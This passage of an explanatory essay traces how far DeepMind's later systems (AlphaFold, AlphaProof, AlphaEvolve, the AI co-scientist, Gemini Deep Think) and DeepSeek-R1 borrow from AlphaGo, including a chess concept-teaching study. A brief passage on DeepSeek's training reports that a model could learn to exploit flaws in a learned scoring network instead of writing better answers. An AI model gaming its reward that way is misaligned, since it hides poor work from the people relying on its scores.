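Here z is the list of intermediate numbers for the position reached, and the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. The researchers chose the solution with the smallest total weight, which sets most weights to zero. This solution should pick out something the better plan increases, such as how active a player's pieces are.

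Most of the candidate concepts were of no use for teaching, so the researchers filtered them. They started from positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, disagreed about the best move, because ideas that appear late in training are more likely to be advanced. Next, they trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on examples of each concept and tested whether it improved on new examples. This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts. Finally, they kept only concepts that patterns from AlphaZero's games could reproduce more accurately than patterns from grandmasters' games, which removed 27.1% of the remainder.

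Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, then tried to learn the concepts. Each solved puzzles based on three or four of them, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. The researchers never named or described the concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
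| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 (25%) to 24 out of 51 (47%). Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move near Black's king, then retreated the bishop to the same square. The pawn move weakened the king's defences so much that White could later give up the queen, the most valuable piece, for a knight and a bishop and still have the better position. Without the pawn move, the sacrifice would have lost. Chess players already knew each part of the plan but not this way of using the parts together, so the plan is partly combinational in Boden's terms.

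Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept, and it is too small to show more than that. It had no control group of grandmasters who solved both sets of puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's solutions, so it can't exclude the possibility that the second set was easier. Seeing the solutions may also have taught the players to look for strange moves in general. The researchers think this is less likely with players who already look for such moves all the time, but they can't rule it out.

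The improvement is also less certain than the reported figures suggest. Scores rose by an average of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12. But scores change by whole puzzles, and they rose for eight concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. With those results, the standard error must be at least about 0.32 if each concept counts as one observation. The improvement is still more than chance would usually produce, but by a much smaller margin.

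The evidence that the concepts were new to people is indirect, too. The filter compared AlphaZero's games with a sample of grandmasters' games, and a player may know an idea without having used it in those games. The grandmasters' descriptions of some of the moves as "something new" and "not natural" add a little support.

Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, found a similar gap in another chess network that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but with only 50% to 65% accuracy in the deeper ones. The deeper layers may represent concepts that humans don't use, or they may represent familiar ones in a form that the test couldn't detect.

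Move 37 may be even harder to teach than these chess plans. KataGo's developer doubts that anyone could explain it usefully in words, because the move depends on a feeling for which positions are better. The developer suggests that professionals who have that feeling today mostly got it by practising with programs.

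## How much AlphaFold and other science systems owe to AlphaGo

DeepMind may have reused AlphaGo's design in its later systems, and outsiders can check this in its published papers. The win over Lee may also have brought the company confidence, money or staff for projects that used other methods. Hassabis does not distinguish between these two kinds of influence in his anniversary essay. His larger argument, that the methods behind Move 37 work outside games, depends on the design having been reused, because a protein program built with other methods is no evidence for it.

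### From Seoul to protein folding

The match prompted DeepMind to start work on proteins. On the night of 13 March 2016, the day of Lee's only win, a film crew followed Hassabis and David Silver, who led the AlphaGo team, through Seoul. In *Know when to fold ’em*, Kahn (2020) quotes Hassabis telling Silver that he had already thought they could solve protein folding, "but now we definitely can do it". In Scientific American's *One of the Biggest Problems in Biology Has Finally Been Solved*, Hassabis says the project began roughly the day after the team came home.

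A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. By one estimate that Kahn cites, working out a single shape with X-rays took about a year and cost $120,000. DeepMind's first idea was to predict the shapes with reinforcement learning, the method it had used for Go, but there were even more possible shapes than moves in Go, and the program had no opponent to play. "You're sort of playing against Nature," Hassabis told Kahn. Supervised learning turned out to be simpler, because biologists had already put about 170,000 measured structures into a public database, the Protein Data Bank.

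DeepMind considered AlphaGo's method for predicting protein structures and chose a different one. The first version of AlphaFold used one neural network to predict the distance between each pair of amino acids and another to predict angles. A conventional program then refined a shape to fit the predictions. These ideas came from protein research. Jinbo Xu, a scientist in Chicago, had pioneered deep learning on similar data and independently proposed predicting distances.

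In 2018 DeepMind entered AlphaFold in CASP, a contest in which teams predict the shapes of proteins that laboratories have measured but not yet published. AlphaFold made the best prediction for 25 of the 43 hardest proteins, while the next team did so for three. But AlphaFold matched the accuracy of X-ray measurements for only about three of the contest's 104 targets.

### How AlphaFold 2 works

DeepMind built a new system for the 2020 contest. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) describe it in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* as completely different from the earlier model.

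AlphaFold 2 begins with a protein's sequence of amino acids and looks up similar sequences in other organisms. If two amino acids tend to change together during evolution, they probably touch in the folded protein. Where biologists have measured the shape of a related protein, the program can use that shape too.

The main part of the network has 48 blocks, which work on two tables of numbers. One table represents the related sequences and the other every pair of amino acids. Each block passes information between the tables. If amino acid A is close to B, and B is close to C, then A and C cannot be far apart, so some of the block's calculations treat the three as a triangle and adjust the numbers for one pair using those for the other two.

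The last part of the network turns the tables into a shape. It starts with every amino acid at the same point, then moves and rotates each one into place. The program feeds the result back through the whole network to refine the structure, making four passes in all.

During training, the network predicted the shapes of proteins from the Protein Data Bank, and the training algorithm compared its predictions with the measured shapes. The algorithm lined up the two structures at each amino acid in turn, measured how far each atom was from its measured position, and capped the largest distances so that they did not dominate the total error. It then adjusted the network to reduce that error. This is supervised learning, which also taught AlphaGo's policy network to imitate human moves.

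DeepMind then used AlphaFold's own predictions as extra training data. The trained network predicted shapes for about 350,000 sequences, and the researchers kept the high-confidence predictions. They trained a new network from scratch, taking 75% of the examples from these predictions and 25% from real structures. To stop the new network from reproducing the old one's answers, they gave it cropped proteins and fewer related sequences. Training on the predictions improved accuracy considerably, though Jumper and colleagues say the design also reaches high accuracy with real structures alone.

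In the 2020 contest, AlphaFold 2's median error along a protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom (about 1.4 ångströms). The next best method's was 2.8. The organisers declared the problem solved. DeepMind had trained AlphaFold 2 in about 11 days on 128 TPU cores, a small fraction of the hardware it had used for AlphaZero.

### What AlphaFold shares with AlphaGo

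Jumper and colleagues describe no reward, self-play or tree search in their article. None of the article's 84 references is a paper about AlphaGo or its successors.

AlphaFold's training on its own predictions looks a little like AlphaGo Zero learning from its own games. But the rules of Go settled who had won each game, so every game gave the network information it did not already have. Nobody measured the structures of the 350,000 proteins to check AlphaFold's predictions, which were filtered only by the network's own confidence in them. Jumper and colleagues compare the technique with one from image recognition, not with anything from games.

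AlphaFold's confidence score is somewhat like AlphaGo's value network, since both estimate how good a result is. AlphaGo used its estimates to decide which moves to explore next. Biologists use AlphaFold's score to judge which parts of a structure to trust. DeepMind also used it to choose among the finished predictions of five separately trained networks, which is a very small search.

In his Nobel lecture, *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI* (2024), Hassabis also described both Go and science as searches guided by a learned model. In his conversation with Manyika, he applied this idea to AlphaFold, which had to find a typical protein's shape among roughly 10^300 possibilities.

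That is a loose description of AlphaFold 2. For the hardest proteins, the network rearranges pieces of the structure through many layers, but it refines one shape, whereas AlphaGo compared many possible moves and replies. A definition of search that includes picking one good answer out of an enormous number of possible ones would also cover a program that translates a sentence.

AlphaFold 2's design is closer to a language model's than to AlphaGo's. It relies on attention, the transformer's central mechanism, which lets a network weigh some parts of its input more heavily than others. DeepMind also hid parts of related protein sequences and trained the network to fill them in, much as researchers had trained BERT, an earlier language model, on sentences with missing words.

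Dean doubts that AlphaFold inherited much from AlphaGo beyond part of its name. At least as far as the design goes, that is closer to the truth than the account often given in news reports. For example, 吳 (2026), in *從擊敗棋王到攻克科學難題 DeepMind解密AI學習進化史*, writes that DeepMind extended AlphaGo's core logic of self-play and learning on its own to AlphaFold.

AlphaFold owes AlphaGo mostly for people and experience. Silver co-authored the AlphaFold 2 paper, and Hassabis thanked the AlphaGo and AlphaZero teams at the end of his Nobel lecture. Rothman (2023) reports in *Starting at Go* that John Jumper, who led the work on AlphaFold 2 and shared the Nobel Prize, joined in 2017 after hearing rumours that DeepMind was moving into protein folding after Go. Jumper brought a background in protein physics that the AlphaGo team did not have, and Hassabis told Rothman that Jumper was critical to solving the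 problem.

Experience with games also helped the team persevere. For six months to a year after DeepMind started again, the new system was worse than the old one. Hassabis told Scientific American that he had seen earlier projects go through the same "valley of death" and recover. Kahn reports that Hassabis managed this with two modes of work. In "strike mode" the team tried to get every last improvement out of an existing system, and in "creative mode" he let performance fall while people tried new ideas.

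DeepMind could afford this because its parent company, Alphabet, covered its losses, which were £470 million in 2018. AlphaGo may have made Alphabet more patient, but Google had bought DeepMind two years before the match. Protein folding had also been on Hassabis's list of problems for AI since the 1990s. AlphaGo probably made AlphaFold happen sooner, but it is much harder to argue that AlphaFold would not exist without it.

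### AlphaProof and the search for proofs

The case for calling AlphaProof a descendant of AlphaGo is much stronger. AlphaProof writes proofs in Lean, a programming language and proof checker for mathematics. A user states a theorem in Lean and then enters commands called tactics, each of which carries out a step such as simplifying an equation or splitting a goal into two. If a tactic works, Lean displays what remains to be proved. Once nothing remains, Lean checks the complete proof.

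Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, treat proving a theorem as a one-player game. The position is whatever remains to be proved, and a move is a tactic. Each tactic earns a reward of −1, so shorter proofs score higher. A single transformer with 3 billion parameters does the work of AlphaGo's two main networks, suggesting tactics and estimating how many more the proof will need.

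The program grows a tree of partial proofs. At each position it selects the tactic with the highest value of

Q + c · π^(1/τ) · √N(parent) / (1 + N)

This is AlphaGo's selection rule with small changes. N and N(parent) count visits, as before, and c again controls how much the program explores. π is the network's probability for the tactic, and τ is a setting that makes the probabilities more or less even. Q now depends on the estimated number of tactics left:

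Q = γ^(tactics left − 1)

Here γ is a number below 1. If γ were 0.9, a tactic that finished the proof would have a Q of 1, and a tactic that began a five-tactic proof would have a Q of about 0.66.

Mathematics required two larger changes to the search. A Go board has at most 361 points to play on, but the number of possible tactics is unlimited, so AlphaProof considers a sample of them and draws more at positions the search keeps returning to. The second change deals with tactics that split a goal into parts that must all be proved. The search gives priority to the part that looks hardest and scores the whole position by it, because proving the easy parts is useless if the hard one can't be proved.

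#### Learning from Lean's verdicts

AlphaProof's training began with human work, as AlphaGo's had. The network first learned to predict text by training on about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of code and mathematics. It then learned to imitate about 300,000 steps from proofs that people had written in Lean.

DeepMind then needed a huge supply of problems for reinforcement learning. In Go, self-play can generate new positions from an empty board, but mathematics has no such starting point, so DeepMind used a version of Gemini to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean. It generated multiple translations of each, which produced about 80 million formal problems. Even mistranslations were useful, because AlphaProof could still try to prove or disprove them.

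For each attempt, the training system chose at random whether AlphaProof should try to prove or disprove the statement. Lean checked the result, and the network learned from the steps of successful proofs and disproofs. The researchers discarded failed attempts, whereas AlphaGo had also learned from the losing side of its games. AlphaProof generated its own experience, but not through self-play as AlphaGo did, because it had no opponent that improved along with it.

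The translation took about 100,000 TPU-days. The main stage of reinforcement learning took about 80,000, equivalent to running 4,000 TPUs for 20 days. Several people who worked on AlphaGo also co-wrote the paper, including Silver, Schrittwieser and Aja Huang, who had placed AlphaGo's stones in Seoul.

#### The 2024 Olympiad

DeepMind tested AlphaProof on the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest of six problems for school students. Experts translated five problems into Lean by hand. AlphaProof solved three of them, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. It failed to solve either problem in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangements.

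The sixth problem was about geometry, and Lean's library lacked many of the concepts needed for it. DeepMind gave the problem to AlphaGeometry 2, which solved it. In AlphaGeometry 2, a language model suggests extra points and lines to draw, and a separate program works out the consequences by fixed rules. The system explores several search trees, but it does not use AlphaGo's combination of a value network and reinforcement learning.

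Together the two systems scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. The mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers marked AlphaProof's three solutions and gave each full marks. AlphaProof took two to three days on each of these problems, while human contestants get nine hours for all six.

AlphaProof spent those days on a second round of reinforcement learning. For each problem, Gemini wrote variants, such as simpler versions and generalisations, and eventually produced hundreds of thousands of them. AlphaProof trained on these until it could solve the original problem.

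Gemini also proposed answers to the four problems that asked contestants to find something, such as all the functions with a certain property, and then prove that they were right. It proposed 500 answers to each, and AlphaProof used AlphaGo-style search to find out which were true. AlphaProof quickly disproved 99% of the wrong answers to the first problem and 98% of those to the second, but only 7% of those to the sixth.

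Tests on 258 older Olympiad problems give an idea of how much the extra computing helped.

| Computing per problem | Problems solved |
| --- | --- |
| Search for 2 minutes on one TPU | 33.2% |
| Search for 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% |
| Training on variants for 50 TPU-days | 53.9% |
| Training on variants for 500 TPU-days | 58.3% |

Searching 360 times longer, for 12 hours, raised the share of problems AlphaProof solved by about ten percentage points. Training on variants of the problems for 500 TPU-days added nearly 15 more, but used a thousand times as much computing as the 12-hour search. With the most computing, AlphaProof solved over 70% of the algebra and number theory problems but only 20% of the combinatorics problems.

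Hassabis is right to call AlphaProof the most direct descendant of AlphaGo's architecture. AlphaProof is also good evidence that the architecture works outside board games, although with substantial help from language models. Hubert and colleagues acknowledge that competition problems use a fixed set of known concepts, while research mathematicians also invent new ones. Google has since moved on to newer systems. According to a headline alongside 吳's article in November 2026, one called Cogentic produced six mathematical proofs in a day and solved a 34-year-old problem. We can't tell from the number of proofs whether Cogentic found them by AlphaGo's methods.

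### AlphaEvolve and the evolution of programs

AlphaEvolve improves computer programs by a process that resembles natural selection. The user describes the problem, supplies a simple program to start from, and writes an evaluator, which is code that scores any proposed solution. According to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), the system then picks some of the better programs found so far and gives them to a language model, which suggests changes. AlphaEvolve runs and scores the new programs, adds the good ones to its collection, and repeats the cycle.

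If the system kept only the highest-scoring programs, its collection would soon fill with near-copies of one program. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) mentions two ways to prevent this. One is to divide the programs into "islands" that evolve mostly apart. The other, called MAP-Elites, is to keep the best program of each type, so that an unusually short program can stay in the collection even if a longer one scores higher.

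The language model is somewhat like AlphaGo's policy network, since it proposes changes that are likely to be worth trying. The evaluator provides a clear score, as the rules of Go do. But AlphaEvolve does not use AlphaGo's tree search, and it has no value network because it can run each program and measure the result. It also uses the scores to improve only the programs, not the language model, whereas AlphaGo Zero's network got stronger with every round.

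People have more to do in science than they did in Go, where the goal was fixed. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering hidden constraints and finding scoring rules that would guide it to valid solutions.

#### Multiplying matrices with 48 multiplications

Hassabis calls AlphaEvolve's new way to multiply matrices its "Move 37 moment". The usual way to multiply two 4×4 matrices takes 64 multiplications. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found how to multiply two 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Applying his method at two levels multiplies two 4×4 matrices with 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), progress on matrices of fixed size then largely stalled for decades.

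AlphaEvolve found a method for multiplying two 4×4 matrices that takes 48 multiplications and works for complex numbers, which include the square root of −1. The method never relies on swapping the order of the entries it multiplies, so those entries can themselves be matrices, and the saving compounds as the matrices get larger. Two 4,096×4,096 matrices can be multiplied by splitting each into a 4×4 grid of blocks and repeating the split until the blocks are single numbers. With six rounds of splitting, this takes 48^6 multiplications instead of 49^6, about 12% fewer.

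Other researchers soon extended the result. *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (2025) gave an equivalent method that uses only ordinary fractions, so it can multiply matrices of real numbers without using complex ones. *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices* (2026) improved the accuracy in March. By September, *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (2026) had a version for any number system that allows division by two.

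The September version needs 48 multiplications and 204 additions and other simple operations, a total of 252. The usual method needs 64 multiplications and 48 additions, a total of 112. The new method is therefore more work for a 4×4 matrix of plain numbers, and it can save time only when the entries are large blocks that take a lot of computation to multiply. The September paper includes no measurements of speed. Neural networks run on matrix multiplication, as Hassabis writes, but that does not mean this discovery makes them faster.

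AlphaEvolve may not have been the first to reach 48 multiplications, either. The 2025 paper with the fractions has a footnote about an earlier announcement of a similar result. DeepMind had worked on the problem in 2022 with AlphaTensor, which did use AlphaZero's methods. AlphaTensor got down to 47 multiplications, but only in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. So the matrix result that Hassabis compares to Move 37 came from a system that owes less to AlphaGo than its predecessor did.

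Groups without DeepMind's background in Go can build similar systems. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source program that can use freely available language models, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks. That suggests AlphaEvolve's success depends more on a capable language model and a good evaluator than on anything particular to AlphaGo.

### Debates between AI scientists

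The AI co-scientist is a team of agents that all run on Gemini. A scientist enters a research goal and gets back a ranked list of hypotheses. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes how the agents divide the work. One agent proposes hypotheses, and another uses web searches to help criticise them. A ranking agent compares hypotheses two at a time by simulating a debate between scientists and choosing a winner. Each hypothesis has an Elo rating. Another agent then improves the hypotheses, and the system uses patterns in the wins and losses to guide the next round.

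Gottweis and colleagues call the co-scientist's debates "self-play". In AlphaGo, self-play changed the networks, so later games had stronger players. The debates change the hypotheses without changing Gemini, so the co-scientist shares AlphaGo's idea of improving through competition but not its training method.

The judging is also much less reliable than in Go. Across 203 research goals, the hypotheses' Elo ratings rose as the system used more computing time. But *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of such systems, warns that tournaments of this kind usually amount to one model grading another. A hypothesis could win debates because it is true or merely because it sounds convincing to Gemini. AlphaGo could also misjudge a position, but it would then lose the game and could learn from the loss.

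Human experts provide a more independent check. They rated hypotheses for 11 biomedical problems without knowing which AI system had written each one, and gave the co-scientist's hypotheses the highest ratings for novelty and impact. The sample is small, and experts can be wrong about untested hypotheses.

#### The test at Imperial College London

The best-known test of the co-scientist came from a team at Imperial College London that studies how genes spread between bacteria. The team was working on stretches of DNA that can build their own protein shells but need a tail from a phage, a virus that infects bacteria, to enter a new cell. The researchers had discovered how the same DNA could turn up in different species, but had not yet published the answer when they asked the co-scientist for an explanation. The system proposed that the shells could join with tails from many kinds of phage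 and so enter more kinds of bacteria, which was what the team had found.

The system could not have copied the finding from a published paper, but much of the answer was already in print. Members of the same team had published a paper in 2023 on how these pieces of DNA take phage tails in order to spread, and the co-scientist could search the literature. The remaining step was to see that the tails could come from phages that infect other species. The researchers also knew the answer when they wrote the question, so they may have unintentionally steered the system toward it.

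Scientists often make discoveries by combining findings that others have published separately, and a tool that did this reliably would be valuable. But the co-scientist still achieved less than Hassabis suggests, because the researchers' years of work included testing the hypothesis in the laboratory, which the system did not do.

The co-scientist's other laboratory tests are more informative in one respect, because nobody knew the answers beforehand. It suggested existing drugs and drug combinations for acute myeloid leukaemia, and some of them killed cancer cells at realistic doses. It also proposed targets for treating liver scarring that showed promise in miniature livers grown from human cells. Experts helped guide the system in all three projects, and none of the tests involved patients. Gottweis and colleagues therefore have some evidence that the system can suggest useful experiments,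 but much less evidence that it can do so because of AlphaGo's methods.

### Which parts the systems inherited

The table compares the systems as DeepMind built them for their own tasks, so the column on reinforcement learning leaves out any reinforcement learning that Google used earlier to train Gemini.

| System | Policy network | Value network | Tree search | Reinforcement learning | Self-play |
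| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaFold 2 | No | No, but it estimates its own accuracy | No | No | No |
| AlphaProof | Yes, for tactics | Yes, for the length of the proof | Yes, adapted from AlphaZero | Yes, from Lean's verdicts | No opponent, but it learns from its own attempts |
| AlphaGeometry 2 | A language model suggests constructions | No | Yes, of a different design | No | No |
| AlphaEvolve | A language model suggests changes to code | No, it runs and scores each program | No, it uses evolution | No | No |
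| AI co-scientist | Language models suggest hypotheses | Language models compare hypotheses | No, it uses a tournament | No | Debates, but without training |

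## How much Gemini and other reasoning models owe to AlphaGo

AlphaEvolve and the AI co-scientist both run on Gemini, so whatever Gemini took from AlphaGo reached them too. Google publishes few details of how it trains Gemini. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, has given a much fuller account of how it trained its own reasoning model, R1, released in January 2025. That account, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), includes a failed attempt to copy AlphaGo.

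### How developers make a reasoning model

Like any language model, a reasoning model first learns to predict text. DeepSeek's base model, V3-Base, was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, mostly from web pages and e-books. Such a model has some knowledge of most subjects and can solve some problems, but not reliably.

The next stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts problems in mathematics, programming and similar subjects, and a program checks its answers against known solutions or tests its code. Training then makes the model more likely to produce the text of its successful attempts.

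The finished model also does more computing when it answers a question. It first writes out its working, which often runs to thousands of tokens. Some systems write several solutions and compare them.

Each of these steps has a counterpart in AlphaGo.

| Step | AlphaGo | Reasoning model | Where the match breaks down |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imitation | Predicted the moves in human games | Predicts text on almost every subject | Text gives the model general knowledge as well as examples of a skill |
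| Trial and error | Played against earlier versions of itself | Attempts problems with checkable answers | The model has no opponent |
| Extra computing before answering | Explored a tree of moves with the help of a value network | Writes long working, sometimes several times over | Most models need neither a tree nor a value network |

AlphaGo trained by playing versions of itself that improved as it did, so the games got harder automatically. A reasoning model has no opponent, and a fixed set of problems doesn't get harder, so its developers have to keep finding problems that it solves some of the time.

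### What DeepSeek achieved with simple rewards

DeepSeek first trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, by applying reinforcement learning to V3-Base without showing it any worked solutions. R1-Zero wrote 16 answers to each question. An answer earned one reward for being correct and another for keeping the working separate from the final answer, regardless of how the model reasoned.

The training algorithm compared each answer's reward, r, with those of the other answers to the same question:

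A = (r − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct, and a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so A is +1.73 for each correct answer and −0.58 for each wrong one. Training makes the tokens in answers with a positive A more likely and those in answers with a negative A less likely. If all 16 answers are wrong, every A is 0 and the model learns nothing from that question.

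AlphaGo's policy network learned from self-play by almost the same rule, with +1 for a win and −1 for a loss in place of A. But both rules are versions of REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992, so DeepSeek could have arrived at its rule without AlphaGo.

DeepSeek's method estimates the model's expected reward by averaging the rewards of the 16 answers, instead of using a value network. A value network would have been about as large as the language model and would have had to predict from a partial answer whether the final answer would be correct.

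R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps. That was well above the average human competitor's score. R1-Zero scored 86.7% when DeepSeek took the most common of its several answers to each question. The starting figure makes the improvement look larger than it was, because a raw base model is poor at answering exam questions. V3, a chatbot that DeepSeek had built from the same base model, scored 39.2%.

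R1-Zero's answers grew longer during training. It began to check its own work and try other approaches, and at one point its use of the word "wait" suddenly increased. DeepSeek presents this as a model discovering how to reason without human examples. But V3-Base's training data included many human solutions, as well as web pages containing answers written by OpenAI's models. To test whether those answers explained the result, DeepSeek repeated the experiment with Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model released before the first reasoning model. It scored 22.3% on AIME, compared with 7.9% for a conventionally trained version of the same model. Copying other reasoning models therefore can't explain the whole effect, though copying human solutions that include checking might explain some of it.

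R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. DeepSeek fixed this in R1 by adding thousands of examples of readable reasoning and more rounds of training. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, about the same as OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model.

DeepSeek had more trouble with tasks such as writing, where answers can't be checked automatically. It used a separate network to score these answers, but only in the final 400 of the 1,700 steps in the last round of reinforcement learning. With more steps, the model could learn to exploit flaws in the scoring network instead of writing better answers. AlphaGo never had this problem because the rules of Go determine who wins.

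### Why DeepSeek gave up on tree search

R1 uses its extra computing to write more. On a set of 366 competition problems from 2024, it solved 61.8% and wrote an average of 8,793 tokens of working per problem. It used fewer than 7,000 on easy problems and more than 18,000 on the hardest. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without this training, solved 24.7% and used an average of 711 tokens.

Taking the most common of 64 answers raised GPT-4o's AIME score only from 9.3% to 13.4%, because each attempt started from nothing. R1 can abandon an approach halfway through an attempt and use what went wrong to choose another. This is a kind of search, but R1 has no separate program like AlphaGo's to store the alternatives, count visits to them and average their evaluations.

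DeepSeek also tried AlphaGo's kind of search. It had the model break its answers into smaller parts, used a value network to help explore different ways of continuing, and trained both the model and the value network on the answers it found. It planned to repeat the cycle so that each round of search would start from better networks.

One obstacle was the number of possible continuations. A language model that chooses from 100,000 tokens at each step can produce 10^500 different passages of 100 tokens, while Dean estimates that Go has roughly 10^360 possible sequences of moves. DeepSeek made the search manageable by limiting how far it could expand from each point, but the search could then get stuck on mediocre answers. The other obstacle was the value network, which guided every step. DeepSeek could not train it to judge partial answers well enough for the cycle to keep improving the model.

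*DeepSeek-R1* reports that tree search could improve a language model's answers when DeepSeek paired the model with a value network that was already trained. But the loop of search and training that had made AlphaGo Zero so strong failed. AlphaProof got a similar loop to work with the help of Lean, but no comparable tool can check a partial argument in ordinary language.

Other researchers have since tried to make the tree smaller. *DeepSearch* (2025) builds tree search into reinforcement learning and treats a passage of 256 tokens as a single move, so an answer of 16,384 tokens is at most 64 moves deep. With longer passages, the search had fewer chances to branch, so it was less likely to find a correct solution.

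By August 2026, the survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026) described language model systems as widely using the kind of tree search found in AlphaGo. Some use it to improve an answer without changing the model. Others use it to produce good solutions for the model to learn from, which is AlphaGo Zero's idea. The searches are often small. The survey gives 20 to 50 simulated runs as typical for AI agents, while AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 search cycles for every move of its training games. Work on using search in training also continues with *OPTS-TTPO* (2026), which combines tree search with a descendant of REINFORCE and cites the AlphaZero and MuZero papers.

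Tree search is thus the clearest case of language model researchers borrowing from AlphaGo. It is also optional, since R1 matched o1 without it.

### What Google has disclosed about Deep Think

Deep Think is a mode in which Gemini spends longer on hard problems. In July 2025 an advanced version solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 35 out of 42 points, enough for a gold medal. Unlike AlphaProof the year before, Deep Think read the official problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language, within the contest's 4.5-hour time limit.

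Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, describe four things that contributed:

- "Parallel thinking", in which the model explores several possible solutions at once and can combine them before answering.
- New reinforcement learning techniques that make use of more data on multi-step reasoning, problem-solving and theorem-proving.
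- Access to a selected collection of high-quality solutions to mathematics problems.
- General hints in the model's instructions on how to approach Olympiad problems.

The collection and the hints may not have mattered much. DeepMind researcher Vinay Ramasesh said that a Deep Think system without Olympiad problems or special instructions could reach the same score, according to The Decoder. Standard Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only 31.5%, so most of the improvement probably came from the other training and the extra computing.

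In his anniversary essay, Hassabis says this result used "an approach inspired by AlphaGo". The phrase could mean reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, considering several lines of thought before choosing one, or running a full tree search with a value network. Luong and Lockhart's description fits the first two readings, but they mention neither a tree nor a value network. Parallel thinking also differs from AlphaGo's search in that a model can use a lemma from one attempted proof in another, whereas a Go program has to choose one move and discard the rest.

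The announcement also leaves out how Google decided which proofs to reward during training. A program can easily check a numerical answer, but an Olympiad solution written in English needs a judge that can follow the argument. If that judge was another language model, the reward was less like AlphaGo's reward for winning a game than the word "inspired" might suggest. If Google used proofs that Lean had checked, the model would owe more to AlphaProof, and through it to AlphaGo.

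Hassabis's essay slightly supports the second possibility, since he credits AlphaProof with "laying the foundation" for Google's most capable general models. Luong and Lockhart instead present the formal systems as a separate line of work continuing alongside Gemini. Some people did move between the projects, including Aja Huang of the AlphaGo team, whom Luong and Lockhart list as a key contributor.

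Two months after the Olympiad, Deep Think also reached gold-medal level at the world finals of a university programming contest. Lin and Cheng (2025) say in *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* that this built directly on the mathematics result. The programming result shows that the methods were useful for more than proofs, but a computer can check the answers in programming too.

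DeepMind tested AlphaGo with and without some of its parts. A similar test of Deep Think, with and without whatever it took from AlphaGo, would settle most of the question of how much it owes to the earlier system.

### Does reinforcement learning add new abilities?

Hassabis values AlphaGo because it went beyond its human examples. A language model may owe its training method to AlphaGo but not go beyond its own human examples in the same way, if reinforcement learning only makes it better at producing answers it could already find.

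Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this with a measure called pass@k. A model attempts each problem k times, and the problem counts as solved if at least one attempt is correct. Pass@1 therefore measures reliability, while pass@256 comes closer to measuring everything the model is able to solve. If a model has a chance p of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is

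1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a test consists of two problems, A and B, and training makes the model much better at A but worse at B.

| | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of solving A in one attempt | 10% | 90% |
| Chance of solving B in one attempt | 2% | 0% |
| Pass@1 | 6% | 45% |
| Pass@10 | 42% | 50% |
| Pass@256 | 99.7% | 50% |

The trained model is far better for anyone who wants a single answer, but it has lost the ability to solve B.

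Yue and colleagues found this pattern in real models, though with a much smaller loss. They trained a base model with 7 billion parameters on competition mathematics and tested it on problems it had not seen. Pass@1 rose from 10.2% to 28.3%, while pass@256 fell from 69.1% to 63.9%. In another experiment, they tested a base model and a trained version of it on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. With many attempts at each problem, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved.

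A model that makes hundreds of attempts could sometimes guess a numerical answer correctly. Yue and colleagues therefore read the working for the 25 hardest school-level problems that the base model had solved. For 24 of them, at least one correct answer came with sound reasoning. They saw the same pattern in programming, where it is very hard to pass every test by guessing.

Two 2026 studies have repeated parts of the result. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* looked at 29 school-level problems that a small model got right only after training. The base model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each. *What Broke & Why* concludes that this kind of training "does not expand" what a model can do. In its experiment, pass@1 rose by 2.1 percentage points and pass@64 fell from 66.7% to 63.3%. On a test of 30 problems, a fall of that size would be a single problem, which is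 too little evidence for such a general conclusion.

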